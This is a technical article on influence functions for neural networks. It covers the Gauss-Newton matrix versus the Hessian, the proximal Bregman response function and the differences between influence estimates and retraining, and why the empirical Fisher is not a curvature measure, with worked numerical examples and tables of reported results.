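H does not generally have low rank, because even one example can give the residual term R a nonzero eigenvalue in every direction. For example, a linear network with n hidden units and a fixed input of 1 has 2n parameters and outputs u = Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ. Under squared error, one training example contributes one outer product to G, so G has rank 1. If the prediction misses the target by r, R has n eigenvalues equal to r and n equal to −r. With 100 million parameters, R has 100 million nonzero eigenvalues, so the Woodbury identity does not reduce the problem to inverting a smaller matrix.

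The Hessian keeps part of the Kronecker structure. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017) show in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* that one example's Hessian block for a layer is also a Kronecker product, of aaᵀ, as before, and the Hessian of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. In plain ReLU networks, the within-layer blocks of H and G are the same, so K-FAC works equally well for H.

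With smooth activation functions, the second factor is harder to compute for H than for G. For G, we can write it as a sum of at most K outer products and backpropagate one vector for each. For H, every smooth activation adds a diagonal matrix of its second derivatives, so we have to backpropagate a full matrix. In a layer with 1,000 outputs, that matrix has a million entries per example, while the vectors for G have at most 10,000 in total if the network has 10 outputs. Botev and colleagues consider it impractical to propagate a full matrix for every example. The added terms can also be negative, so the resulting block may have negative eigenvalues.

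The stored gradients are not enough to project H. That requires a Hessian-vector product for each row of Φ, averaged over the training data. For 10,000 projected dimensions, that means 10,000 products for every training example, and the projected matrix could still be indefinite.

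## What question does a Gauss-Newton influence estimate answer?

An influence estimate that replaces the Hessian H with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix G only approximates how the minimum of the training loss moves, but it is exact for the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Bae and colleagues formulated. The PBRF gives a trained model's new parameters when one example gains or loses weight, while two penalties keep the model near its current predictions and parameters. Its derivative at zero extra weight is −(G + λI)⁻¹g, even if the training loss has many minima or training stopped before reaching one.

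### The Bregman divergence

The PBRF measures changes in the model's predictions with the Bregman divergence. Let φᵢ(u) be the loss on training example i as a function of the network's outputs u. The divergence between new outputs u and old outputs u′ is

Dᵢ(u, u′) = φᵢ(u) − φᵢ(u′) − ∇φᵢ(u′)ᵀ(u − u′).

The divergence is the height of the loss at u above its tangent at u′. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative when the loss is convex in the outputs. It is zero when the outputs have not changed.

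For the squared error ½‖u − y‖², the divergence is ½‖u − u′‖², half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. Suppose the target is 4 and the output moves from 1 to 2. The loss falls from 4.5 to 2, while its tangent at the old output falls to 1.5, so the divergence is 0.5. If the target were −4, the loss would rise from 12.5 to 18 and the tangent would rise to 17.5, so the divergence would still be 0.5.

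For softmax cross-entropy with correct class c, the linear part of the loss, −u_c, coincides with its own tangent and cancels. What remains is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the old probabilities π′ to the new probabilities π:

D(u, u′) = Σₖ π′ₖ log(π′ₖ/πₖ)

If the probabilities of three classes change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.027. The loss would rise from 0.36 to 0.51 if the first class were correct, and fall from 1.61 to 1.20 if the second were. The divergence is the same in both cases because it does not involve the label.

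Bae and colleagues point out that, for these two losses, penalizing the divergence is equivalent to training on a dataset in which the model's own predictions replace the labels. A change in the predictions therefore receives the same penalty whether it improves or worsens the fit to the actual labels.

### The proximal Bregman objective

Let θ_s be the parameters at which training ended, converged or not. For a training example m with extra weight ε, the proximal Bregman objective is

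P_ε(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(uᵢ(θ), uᵢ(θ_s)) + ε ℓₘ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖².

The PBRF is the θ that minimizes P_ε, as a function of ε. Each of the three terms has a separate role:

- The average divergence penalizes changes in the predictions on the training inputs.
- The weighted loss εℓₘ pushes the model to fit example m better if ε is positive and worse if ε is negative.
- The squared distance penalizes any movement of the parameters, even in directions that leave every training prediction unchanged.

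At ε = 0 only the two penalties remain. Both are zero at θ_s, and the squared distance is positive everywhere else, so θ_s is the unique minimizer. The ordinary response function requires a training loss with a single minimum and a model that has reached it, whereas the proximal Bregman objective satisfies the corresponding conditions by construction.

Removing example m from the training set corresponds to ε = −1/N. The example's divergence and loss then partly cancel, leaving, up to a constant, −(1/N)dₘᵀ(u − u_s), where u_s is the old output on example m and dₘ is the gradient of its loss with respect to the outputs at θ_s. This term is linear in the outputs, so it pushes them with constant force in the direction that raises the loss on m. The other examples' divergences oppose this push. If nothing opposes it strongly enough, the objective may have no minimizer at ε = −1/N, although the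 derivative at ε = 0 still exists. This happens in the two-parameter network u = ab at a = b = 1, with its single training point and λ = 0.1.

### Why the residual term drops out

At the minimizer the gradient of P_ε is zero. Let dᵢ be the output gradient of example i at θ, and dᵢˢ the same gradient at θ_s. By the chain rule,

(1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ(dᵢ − dᵢˢ) + ε∇ℓₘ(θ) + λ(θ − θ_s) = 0.

To apply the implicit function theorem, we differentiate the left-hand side with respect to θ. The average over the training examples contributes

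(1/N) Σᵢ [JᵢᵀH_yJᵢ + Σₖ (dᵢₖ − dᵢₖˢ)∇²uᵢₖ].

This has the same form as H = G + R, except that dᵢ − dᵢˢ replaces the output gradient in the residual term R. At θ_s the difference is zero for every example, so only G remains. The squared distance adds λI. If the loss is convex in the outputs, G + λI is positive definite, and the theorem gives

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹g.

This argument, unlike the earlier one for dropping R, does not require the network to be nearly linear or to fit its training data well. In the earlier one-parameter model, which predicts θ for one example and θ² for the other, H gives the correct rate for the minimum of the training loss (0.57), and G gives the correct rate for the PBRF as λ approaches zero (0.8).

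Bae and colleagues originally derived the formula under narrower conditions. They differentiated the PBRF only for linear models, where the Jacobian is constant and the Hessian of the training loss equals G. For neural networks, they changed the objective instead. They linearized the outputs around θ_s, replaced the loss in the divergence with a quadratic approximation, and linearized the loss on example m. The resulting objective is quadratic in θ, and its exact minimizer is the damped Gauss-Newton estimate.

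Their quadratic expansion of the loss lacks a factor of ½. It should read

φ(u) ≈ φ(u_s) + ∇φ(u_s)ᵀ(u − u_s) + ½(u − u_s)ᵀH_y(u − u_s).

Without the ½, the minimizer would involve (2G + λI)⁻¹. The published result is still correct because the derivation also omits a factor of 2 when differentiating the quadratic, and the two errors cancel.

Grosse and colleagues apply the implicit function theorem directly to the proximal Bregman objective and state the formula with G for networks in general, without the earlier restriction to linear models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. The outputs must be twice continuously differentiable in the parameters, and the loss must be convex and twice continuously differentiable in the outputs. A ReLU network meets these conditions only away from its kinks.

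### A numerical check

We can check the formula on the two-parameter network with target 4, a = b = 1 and λ = 0.1. The objective is

½(ab − 1)² + (ε/2)(ab − 4)² + 0.05[(a − 1)² + (b − 1)²].

The gradient of the example's loss is g = −3(1, 1), and G has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1). Each parameter should therefore move at a rate of 3/2.1 ≈ 1.43 per unit of ε. By symmetry the exact minimizer has a = b, so we can find it by solving a cubic equation.

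| ε | Exact minimizer, a = b | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0141 | 1.0143 |
| 0.1 | 1.124 | 1.143 |
| 1 | 1.575 | 2.429 |

Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the error almost a hundredfold, from 0.019 to 0.0002, as we would expect if the derivative is exact. At ε = 1 the estimate is far off, because the network and the divergence are both nonlinear and the linear estimate uses only information about them at the starting point.

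Taking the 2022 expansion literally, without its ½, would give a rate of 3/4.1 ≈ 0.73. The estimate at ε = 0.01 would then be 1.0073, which implies about half the actual movement.

### Five sources of disagreement with retraining

The PBRF also helps explain why influence estimates so often disagree with leave-one-out retraining (LOO). Bae and colleagues move from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time, and measure how much each change alters the network's outputs.

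The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from the original random initialization (a cold start) and continuing from θ_s (a warm start). If the training loss has many minima, the two can end at different parameters. In the two-parameter network, gradient descent with very small steps goes from a = b = 1 to a = b = 2. If it starts from a = 2 and b = 0, it ends at about a = 2.54 and b = 1.57.

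Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖² to the warm-start objective produces the *proximity gap*. Replacing the training loss with the divergence then produces the *non-convergence gap*, which is mainly the effect of training the model further. The *linearization error* comes from replacing the PBRF with its linear approximation, and the *solver error* comes from computing the inverse approximately.

The table follows these steps in the two-parameter network, starting from a = b = 1 with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1.

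| Calculation | Resulting a = b | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start training with the extra weight | 2.000 | – |
| Add the proximity penalty | 1.989 | 0.011 |
| Replace the training loss with the divergence | 1.124 | 0.865 |
| Use the linear estimate | 1.143 | 0.019 |

Nearly all the disagreement comes from unfinished training. The warm-start model would move to a = b = 2 even without the extra weight, so the weight doesn't cause that movement.

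An approximate solver would add another difference. Ten terms of the LiSSA series with a step size of 0.1 give a rate of 1.29 instead of 1.43, the same rate as an exact solution gives with λ = 0.32. Bae and colleagues cite earlier work showing that stopping LiSSA early adds damping in this way.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* calls the differences that arise before linearization "gaps" because each separates the answers to two different questions. If the goal is to estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), only linearization and the solver introduce errors.

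### The 2022 experiments

Bae and colleagues trained each network, chose 20 training examples at random, and carried out every step of the decomposition for each deletion. Cold-start retraining used the original initialization, and also the original batch order to limit noise. Every other retraining started from θ_s and lasted half as many epochs as the original run. They computed the influence estimates with LiSSA, using G.

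The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data at each step. The handwritten-digit classifiers used 10% of MNIST, and the transformer was a two-layer language model trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text.

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
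| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, full MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
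| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Together, the gaps account for nearly all the disagreement in every neural network, though for AlexNet the proximity gap is smaller than the solver error. The transformer has by far the largest linearization error, but linearization and solver error together make up only about 5% of its total disagreement.

These distances explain why the estimates disagree with retraining, but they are weak evidence that the estimates follow the PBRF. Removing one example among thousands barely changes the PBRF, so even an estimate of no change could be close to it. The gaps, by contrast, can include the effects of many epochs of further training.

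Correlations are a better test. For the networks trained on MNIST, Bae and colleagues correlated the influence estimates with the changes in test loss under cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. Each cell gives the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation.

| Model | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
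| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The estimates follow the PBRF much more closely than they follow either kind of retraining, but the rank correlations are weaker for LeNet, VGG13 and ResNet-20. A Pearson correlation of 0.93 with a Spearman correlation of 0.52 suggests that a few deletions with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, and that the order of the rest is less reliable. With only 20 deletions, the 95% interval around 0.52 is also wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

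The figures for the multilayer perceptron on MNIST also differ between two tables in the paper. The second gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for the Pearson correlation with cold-start retraining, and 0.91 instead of 0.99 for the Spearman correlation with the PBRF. The conclusion is the same with either set. The paper reports no such correlations for the transformer, the model most like those researchers now study with influence functions.

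In further experiments with the multilayer perceptron, wider networks had smaller linearization errors, while depth had no strong effect. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Removing larger groups of examples sharply increased the linearization error.

### Does G match the PBRF better than H?

If the derivative of the PBRF involves G, an estimate based on H should match the PBRF less well than one based on G. Bae and colleagues tested this on multilayer perceptrons by running LiSSA with each matrix. The table gives each estimate's correlation with the PBRF for two regression datasets, Concrete and Energy, and two image datasets.

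| Dataset | Pearson, G | Pearson, H | Spearman, G | Spearman, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

G has a higher rank correlation than H on all four datasets, as the derivation predicts. The Pearson correlations are nearly equal on every dataset except Concrete. H does well enough to suggest that the residual term had a limited effect in these small networks, but 20 deletions per dataset are too few to determine the size of that effect.

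Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC, an approximation to G, by comparing how well its estimates and LiSSA's matched the PBRF. They found that EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. The PBRF suits this comparison because it gives both methods the same well-defined target. If the estimates were compared with retraining instead, the differences between the methods would be mixed with the much larger discrepancies that both share.

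### Damping as a proximity penalty

In the PBRF, the damping strength λ determines how strongly the objective penalizes movement of the parameters, so it helps define the response being estimated, even though damping looks like a numerical fix in the ordinary influence formula. Two researchers who use different values of λ are estimating different responses, and both estimates may be correct.

Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue h, the response is proportional to 1/(h + λ). When h is much larger than λ, the penalty on changed predictions limits the movement. When h is much smaller, the penalty on the parameters does. If λ is far above every eigenvalue, G hardly matters, and

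(G + λI)⁻¹g ≈ g/λ.

The parameters then move by −(ε/λ)g, which is one gradient step on example m with learning rate ε/λ. The influence on a query becomes −∇fᵀg/λ, which measures how similar the two gradients are. Since 1/λ is the same for every training example, the ranking depends only on the dot product of the gradients.

The ranking can change along the way. Suppose G has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and the query's gradient has a component of 1 along each eigenvector. Example A has a gradient of 3 along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 10, and example B has a gradient of 1 along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.1.

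| λ | Size of A's influence | Size of B's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.010 |

With little damping, B has about 17 times as much influence as A, because the model can respond to B without changing its training predictions much. When the damping λ exceeds 4.85, A has more influence than B, and as λ grows the ratio approaches 3 to 1, which is the ratio the gradients alone give.

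Bae and colleagues suggest reading the proximity penalty as a limit on further training. For quadratic losses, stopping gradient descent early acts much like penalizing the squared distance from the starting point, so a larger λ corresponds roughly to fewer training steps after the change in the data. In their experiments, more damping reduced the linearization and solver errors, which made the estimates more accurate for the PBRF, but it also widened the proximity gap, which moved the PBRF further from retraining.

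The penalty also depends on the network's parameterization. The two-parameter network has the same output with a = 4 and b = ¼ as with a = b = 1. But at λ = 1, the output responds to extra weight on a training example at a rate of 2.82 in the first case and 2 in the second. This difference comes from the squared distance between parameters, since the divergence depends only on outputs.

### Later uses of the PBRF

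*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) adapts the PBRF to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, to predict the effect of adding or deleting a link. Its objective keeps both penalties but replaces the loss on one example with the difference between the training losses on the original and edited graphs. The paper also adds a term for the direct effect of the edit, since changing a link alters the network's predictions even if its parameters stay the same.

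The new method's predictions reached correlations of up to 0.95 with the measured effects of single edits, and 0.84 when 100 links were inserted at once. These effects were measured by minimizing the PBRF objective, starting from the existing parameters. An earlier method reached only 0.09 and 0.14 on two of the measures, but its predictions were compared with models retrained on the ordinary loss. Because the two methods were tested against different targets, the figures do not show how much better the new method would predict ordinary retraining.

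Heo and colleagues also ran a test that did not use the PBRF as its target. They made the link edits that their method predicted would lower the validation loss, then trained and evaluated models on the edited graphs. Test accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1% on Cora, from 69.3% to 69.6% on CiteSeer and from 75.6% to 76.4% on PubMed. The gains on CiteSeer and PubMed are within the reported variation. The predictions also include the direct effect of the edits, so the improvement is not evidence for the PBRF alone.

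Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, apply the PBRF to activation steering, which changes a language model's internal activations as it generates text. They use influence scores to choose which examples of a concept, such as toxicity, should count most in setting the direction of the change. They interpret (G + λI)⁻¹ as reducing the weight of parameter directions in which small changes would strongly alter the model's predictions, so an example scores highly if it strengthens the concept without changing much else.

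They estimate G from 100 extracts of Wikipedia articles as a substitute for the models' training data. The penalty therefore applies to changed predictions on those extracts, and behaviour on other kinds of text can change without penalty if predictions on the extracts stay the same. So the question an influence estimate answers also depends on the data used to estimate G.

With influence weights, one steering method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 9.5% to 1.8% on Gemma-2-2B and from 10.1% to 5.2% on Llama-3.2-3B, as judged by another language model. Dixon and colleagues note that their score reduces to plain gradient similarity as λ grows without limit. They compare influence weights with equal weights but do not test the gradient-similarity version, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the curvature matrix.

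### Is the PBRF what users want to know?

One can object that the PBRF matches the estimator because Bae and colleagues designed it to. According to Heo and colleagues, other researchers had already proposed the damped Gauss-Newton formula as an approximation to the classical one, and Bae and colleagues then supplied a response function to go with it. Since the formula is the exact derivative of that function, the two must agree for small enough changes. A high correlation with the PBRF therefore shows that the solver is accurate and that removing one example is a small enough change, but it doesn't show that the PBRF is worth knowing.

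Many users want to know whether a model would still show a behaviour if it had never seen a particular document. The PBRF instead starts from a model that has already learned from the document and penalizes changes to its predictions. If the document helped produce an ability that the model now uses on many other texts, losing that ability would incur a large penalty.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect influence functions to miss important nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that work together) or a global rearrangement of the model's internal representations. They say they do not address how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they want to understand.

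Bae and colleagues reply that leave-one-out (LOO) retraining is not an ideal target either. If training stopped early, much of the change after retraining comes from the extra training, which they regard as a nuisance. Earlier studies reduced this problem by adding strong weight decay or training to convergence, but people do not usually train networks that way. They also argue that the main uses of influence functions, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, do not require an exact match with LOO.

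To support this last point, they gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a subset of MNIST and ranked all the examples by the estimated effect of removing each one on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions performed similarly. A random 20% of the examples would contain about 20% of the mislabelled ones. The result shows that the scores are useful, but it is little evidence about the choice of target, because a mislabelled example usually has a large gradient, so gᵀM⁻¹g tends to be large for almost any positive definite matrix M, including the identity.

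The reply is convincing about unfinished training, which is unrelated to the example in question, but less convincing about the proximity gap, because that gap depends on λ, which the researcher chooses, often for numerical reasons.

Better evidence comes from a test that Bae and colleagues call two-stage LOO. They continued training from θ_s twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the resulting parameters. This subtraction removes most of the effect of longer training. Both runs use the ordinary training loss, so nothing in the procedure is designed to match the estimator. The table gives the Pearson and Spearman correlations with influence estimates, which here used H instead of G.

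| Dataset | Warm-start retraining | Two-stage LOO | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 / 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.92 / 0.75 | 0.95 / 0.83 |
| MNIST | 0.21 / −0.14 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.98 / 0.81 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.88 |

The correlations with two-stage LOO are lower than with the PBRF but much higher than with ordinary warm-start retraining, so influence estimates capture part of the real effect of removing an example from continued training. But both two-stage runs start from θ_s, so the test leaves out the warm-start gap, which was the largest source of disagreement in half of the neural networks in the decomposition above. Whether the estimates also predict the outputs of models trained from scratch on different subsets of the data has to be tested separately.

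## Is the empirical Fisher a measure of curvature?

The empirical Fisher (EF) measures how large the gradients of individual training examples are and how much they vary, which is generally not the same as curvature. It approximates the Fisher information matrix F and the Hessian H only if the training labels look like random draws from the model's own predictions. Many papers still use it in place of F because they can compute it directly from the training gradients.

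### Training labels are not samples from the model

The empirical Fisher is the average outer product of the training gradients:

EF = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ

F has the same form, but averages over all the labels the model could predict for each input. Kunstner and colleagues point out that EF, despite its name, is not a Monte Carlo estimate of F, because it uses the labels in the dataset rather than labels drawn from the model's predictions.

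Suppose a two-class classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 on 10,000 inputs that all have the same Jacobian J. If we sample labels from the model, the average squared output gradient is close to 0.09, the correct value. If all 10,000 training labels are class 1, the empirical Fisher uses 0.01 for every input. More data of the same kind does not help, because the error is not sampling noise.

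*Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, justifies the substitution by treating the model as if it assigned all probability to the correct label, which the paper describes as the most important label for the loss. But if the model did predict the correct label with certainty, the gradient and both matrices would be zero. In the example above, nine tenths of the curvature comes from the other label, even though the correct label alone determines the loss.

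*FAdam* (2024) gives a practical reason for using the data rather than samples from the model, which is that sampling is not always straightforward. Some models of complicated data do need long simulations to produce a sample, but for a classifier or a next-token predictor, sampling a label takes one random draw from a list of probabilities.

### What squared residuals do to the matrix

For the squared error ½(u − y)² with a single output, each gradient is the residual rᵢ times ∇uᵢ, so

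EF = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ²∇uᵢ∇uᵢᵀ.

The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix G, which equals F here, is the same average without the factor rᵢ².

In the two-parameter network u = ab at a = b = 1, we can change the residual by changing the target. The table gives each matrix's eigenvalue along (1, 1).

| Target | Residual | H | G | EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.02 |
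| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

As the fit improves, H approaches G, while EF falls to zero. EF equals G only when the residual is 1 or −1.

EF also has the wrong units for a curvature matrix. If we multiply the loss by 10, H and G grow tenfold, but EF grows a hundredfold because it contains the square of the gradient. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) uses this argument to rule out any proportionality between EF and curvature that holds regardless of the scale of the loss.

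### A Gauss-Newton matrix without the usual guarantee

One argument for EF is that it fits the definition of a generalized Gauss-Newton matrix if the inner function returns p, the probability of an example's actual label, and the outer function is −log. The outer function's second derivative is 1/p², so the example contributes

∇p∇pᵀ/p² = ∇log p ∇log pᵀ.

This is the example's contribution to EF. The part of its Hessian that this split leaves out is −∇²p/p.

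Kunstner and colleagues accept that the algebra is correct but argue that the split defeats the purpose of a Gauss-Newton matrix. The omitted part contains the gradient of the outer function, which normally shrinks as the model fits better. Here that gradient is −1/p, and its absolute value is never less than 1 because p is a probability, so a better fit does not ensure that the omitted part is small.

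Under squared error, the probability is proportional to exp(−½r²), where r is the residual, so taking the logarithm cancels the exponential. The empirical Fisher includes the curvature of the logarithm but omits that of the exponential. When the two-parameter network fits its target perfectly, the empirical Fisher is zero, so the omitted part is the whole Hessian.

The amended definition of G that Kunstner and colleagues propose therefore excludes this split. It requires that the outer function's gradient can reach zero for each example, but not that one setting of the parameters achieves this for every example at once.

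### Does EF approach the Fisher at a minimum?

Another common argument is that EF approaches F once the model fits the data well. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) uses a version of it, based on the classical result that the Fisher is close to the Hessian near the true parameters. Kunstner and colleagues set out two conditions that this argument needs:

- The model must be correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of labels for every input.
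- There must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, for training to recover those parameters.

If both hold, EF at the minimum converges to F as the number of examples grows, and both converge to H.

To see why the distribution of labels matters, take a group of examples that all have the same Jacobian J and a predicted probability of 0.9 for class 1. The table shows the number that multiplies JᵀJ in each matrix.

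| Share of labels that are class 1 | F | EF |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The matrices agree only if the predicted probability for a group of examples matches the actual frequency in that group. A misspecified model can predict the wrong probability for a group even at the minimum of its loss, because errors on other groups can cancel that group's error in the total gradient.

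The four-point regression from the first section shows the same problem at an exact minimum. The gradients at θ* = 2 are 1, 1, 4 and −6, which sum to zero. H, G and F are all 2.5, but EF is (1 + 1 + 16 + 36)/4 = 13.5. Part of the gap exists because the model assumes a label variance of 1, while the average squared residual is 3.75. If we set the assumed variance to 3.75, F becomes 0.67 and EF becomes 0.96. EF is still 44% larger than F because the largest residuals occur where x is largest.

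In *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) give the simpler example of estimating the mean of some data under squared error. H and F are both the identity, while EF is the covariance matrix of the data, no matter how much data there is. They therefore choose not to call EF an "empirical Fisher".

#### Accurate models can be misspecified

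Good accuracy does not show that a model is correctly specified. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 1,000 points from two Gaussian classes. Logistic regression is correctly specified if the two classes have the same covariance, and in that case EF approximated F well at the minimum, with 73% accuracy. EF approximated F poorly when one class had a wider spread, and when the classes had opposite correlations between the features, although accuracy was at least 85% in both cases.

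#### Overparameterized networks

A deep network can represent many label distributions, which helps with the first condition but makes the second harder to meet. When a network can fit almost every training label, its predictions approach those labels rather than the distribution they came from. *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (2024) notes that a matrix based on the true label distribution gets closer to F as the model learns that distribution. EF uses only the observed labels, so memorizing them does not have the same effect.

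Suppose that 90% of labels for some type of input are class 1, but the network memorizes each example and gives its actual label a probability of 0.99. EF is then 1/99 of F. If that probability is 1 − δ, EF is δ/(1 − δ) times F, so EF shrinks relative to F as the network becomes more confident. Under squared error, EF approaches zero as the network fits the labels more closely, while H generally does not.

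Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that the approximation is invalid for any finite weights. They treat the data distribution as putting all its probability on each example's label, so the model can match it only by predicting every label with certainty, which would require infinitely large weights in a softmax classifier. Their conclusion is too strong, because EF can still be close to F on average when many examples have similar inputs, as in the 90% row of the table. Their argument applies better to networks that memorize individual labels.

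#### How large is the gap in trained networks?

Thomas and colleagues show that the squared distance between F and EF is at most a constant times the χ² divergence between the data and the model's predictions. If the model assigns probability q to an example's label, this divergence is (1 − q)/q, which is 0.01 when q is 0.99 and 99 when q is 0.01. If 99 examples have q = 0.99 and one has q = 0.01, the average loss is about 0.06, but the average divergence is 1. The bound can therefore be loose even when the training loss is low.

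They also measured the matrices in logistic regression models, small fully connected networks and small convolutional networks, trained on three image datasets. They shrank the images to 7 by 7 grey pixels so that they could calculate the matrices exactly. EF and F could differ considerably even when the training loss was low. After the early part of training, H, F and EF were closely aligned, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. H and F were also similar in size, but EF was larger.

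Misclassified examples could explain this result, even though a network that memorizes its labels should have an EF smaller than F. If a two-class model gives the actual label a probability of 0.01, the example contributes 0.9801 JᵀJ to EF and only 0.0099 JᵀJ to F. A few such examples can outweigh many well-fitted ones, so the scale of EF can be too large or too small.

### Errors in optimization

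Much of the evidence about EF comes from optimization, where researchers multiply the gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix before taking a step. Using F as the matrix gives the natural gradient.

Martens criticizes EF mainly because, unlike F and H, it is not in general an average of the examples' Hessians. He also reports that in Schraudolph's experiments and his own, G worked much better than EF as a curvature matrix for training neural networks.

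Martens's example is the loss ½θ², which has gradient θ and curvature 1. F is also 1, but EF is θ². Dividing the gradient by EF gives 1/θ, so steps are small far from the minimum and large close to it. With a step size of 0.1, an update moves θ from 10 to 9.99 and from 0.1 to −0.9. With F, the same step size moves θ from 10 to 9 and from 0.1 to 0.09. Martens acknowledges that, unlike most training, the example has no gradient noise. He adds that estimating EF from past gradients, as many optimizers do, may avoid the problem because the estimate shrinks more slowly.

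Kunstner and colleagues found that EF was wrong in direction as well as scale. On a linear regression with 1,000 points, steps based on F followed the curvature of the loss, while steps based on EF followed a distorted path and did worse than ordinary gradient descent. They then compared the methods on seven real datasets, two for classification and five for regression, choosing the step size and damping separately for each method and dataset.

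The empirical Fisher worked well on the classification dataset a1a. On BreastCancer, its directions were reasonable but its step lengths were poor. On the Boston housing data, some of its updates pointed almost directly away from the natural gradient. Starting close to the minimum there removed most of the difference, while starting far away produced very small steps.

The step sizes that Kunstner and colleagues selected show how unreliable the scale of EF is. Across the seven datasets, the best step size ranged from about 0.18 to 1.8 for F and from about 0.04 to 2,400 for EF. All these models were linear, because they wanted simple counterexamples to general claims about EF. The results refute those claims but do not measure how large the errors are in a typical neural network.

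### EF as a measure of gradient noise

Kunstner and colleagues suggest that EF may work in practice because it measures gradient noise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the training gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at a time. If ḡ is the average gradient and Σ is the covariance matrix of the individual gradients, then

EF = Σ + ḡḡᵀ.

At a minimum of the training loss, the mean gradient ḡ is zero, so the empirical Fisher (EF) is exactly the covariance of the per-example gradients. A single random example therefore estimates the training gradient least reliably in the directions where EF is largest.

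An optimizer can use this information to take smaller steps where the gradient is noisy. With one parameter, the scaling that minimizes the expected squared error of a noisy gradient is ḡ²/(ḡ² + σ²), where ḡ is the average gradient, σ² is the noise variance, and the denominator is EF. If ḡ is 1, a noise variance of 0.25 gives a factor of 0.8 and a variance of 9 gives 0.1. Kunstner and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but do not demonstrate it. They note that computing the full scaling matrix exactly would require every training gradient, which would defeat the purpose of sampling.

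Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, which approximates the diagonal of EF, and divides its step by the square root of that average. This removes the size of the gradient from the step rather than correcting for curvature, although *FAdam* presents it as natural gradient descent. In Martens's example, dividing by the square root of EF gives steps of the same length everywhere. Kunstner and colleagues conclude that the square root avoids very large steps near a minimum but moves the method further from the natural gradient.

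*A Stable Whitening Optimizer for Efficient Neural Network Training* (2025) also uses the square root of EF and describes EF as an uncentred covariance of gradients. Subtracting the average gradient before computing the covariance made no practical difference. This suggests that ḡḡᵀ had little effect on the optimizer, which fits the noise interpretation.

#### Noise and curvature carry different information

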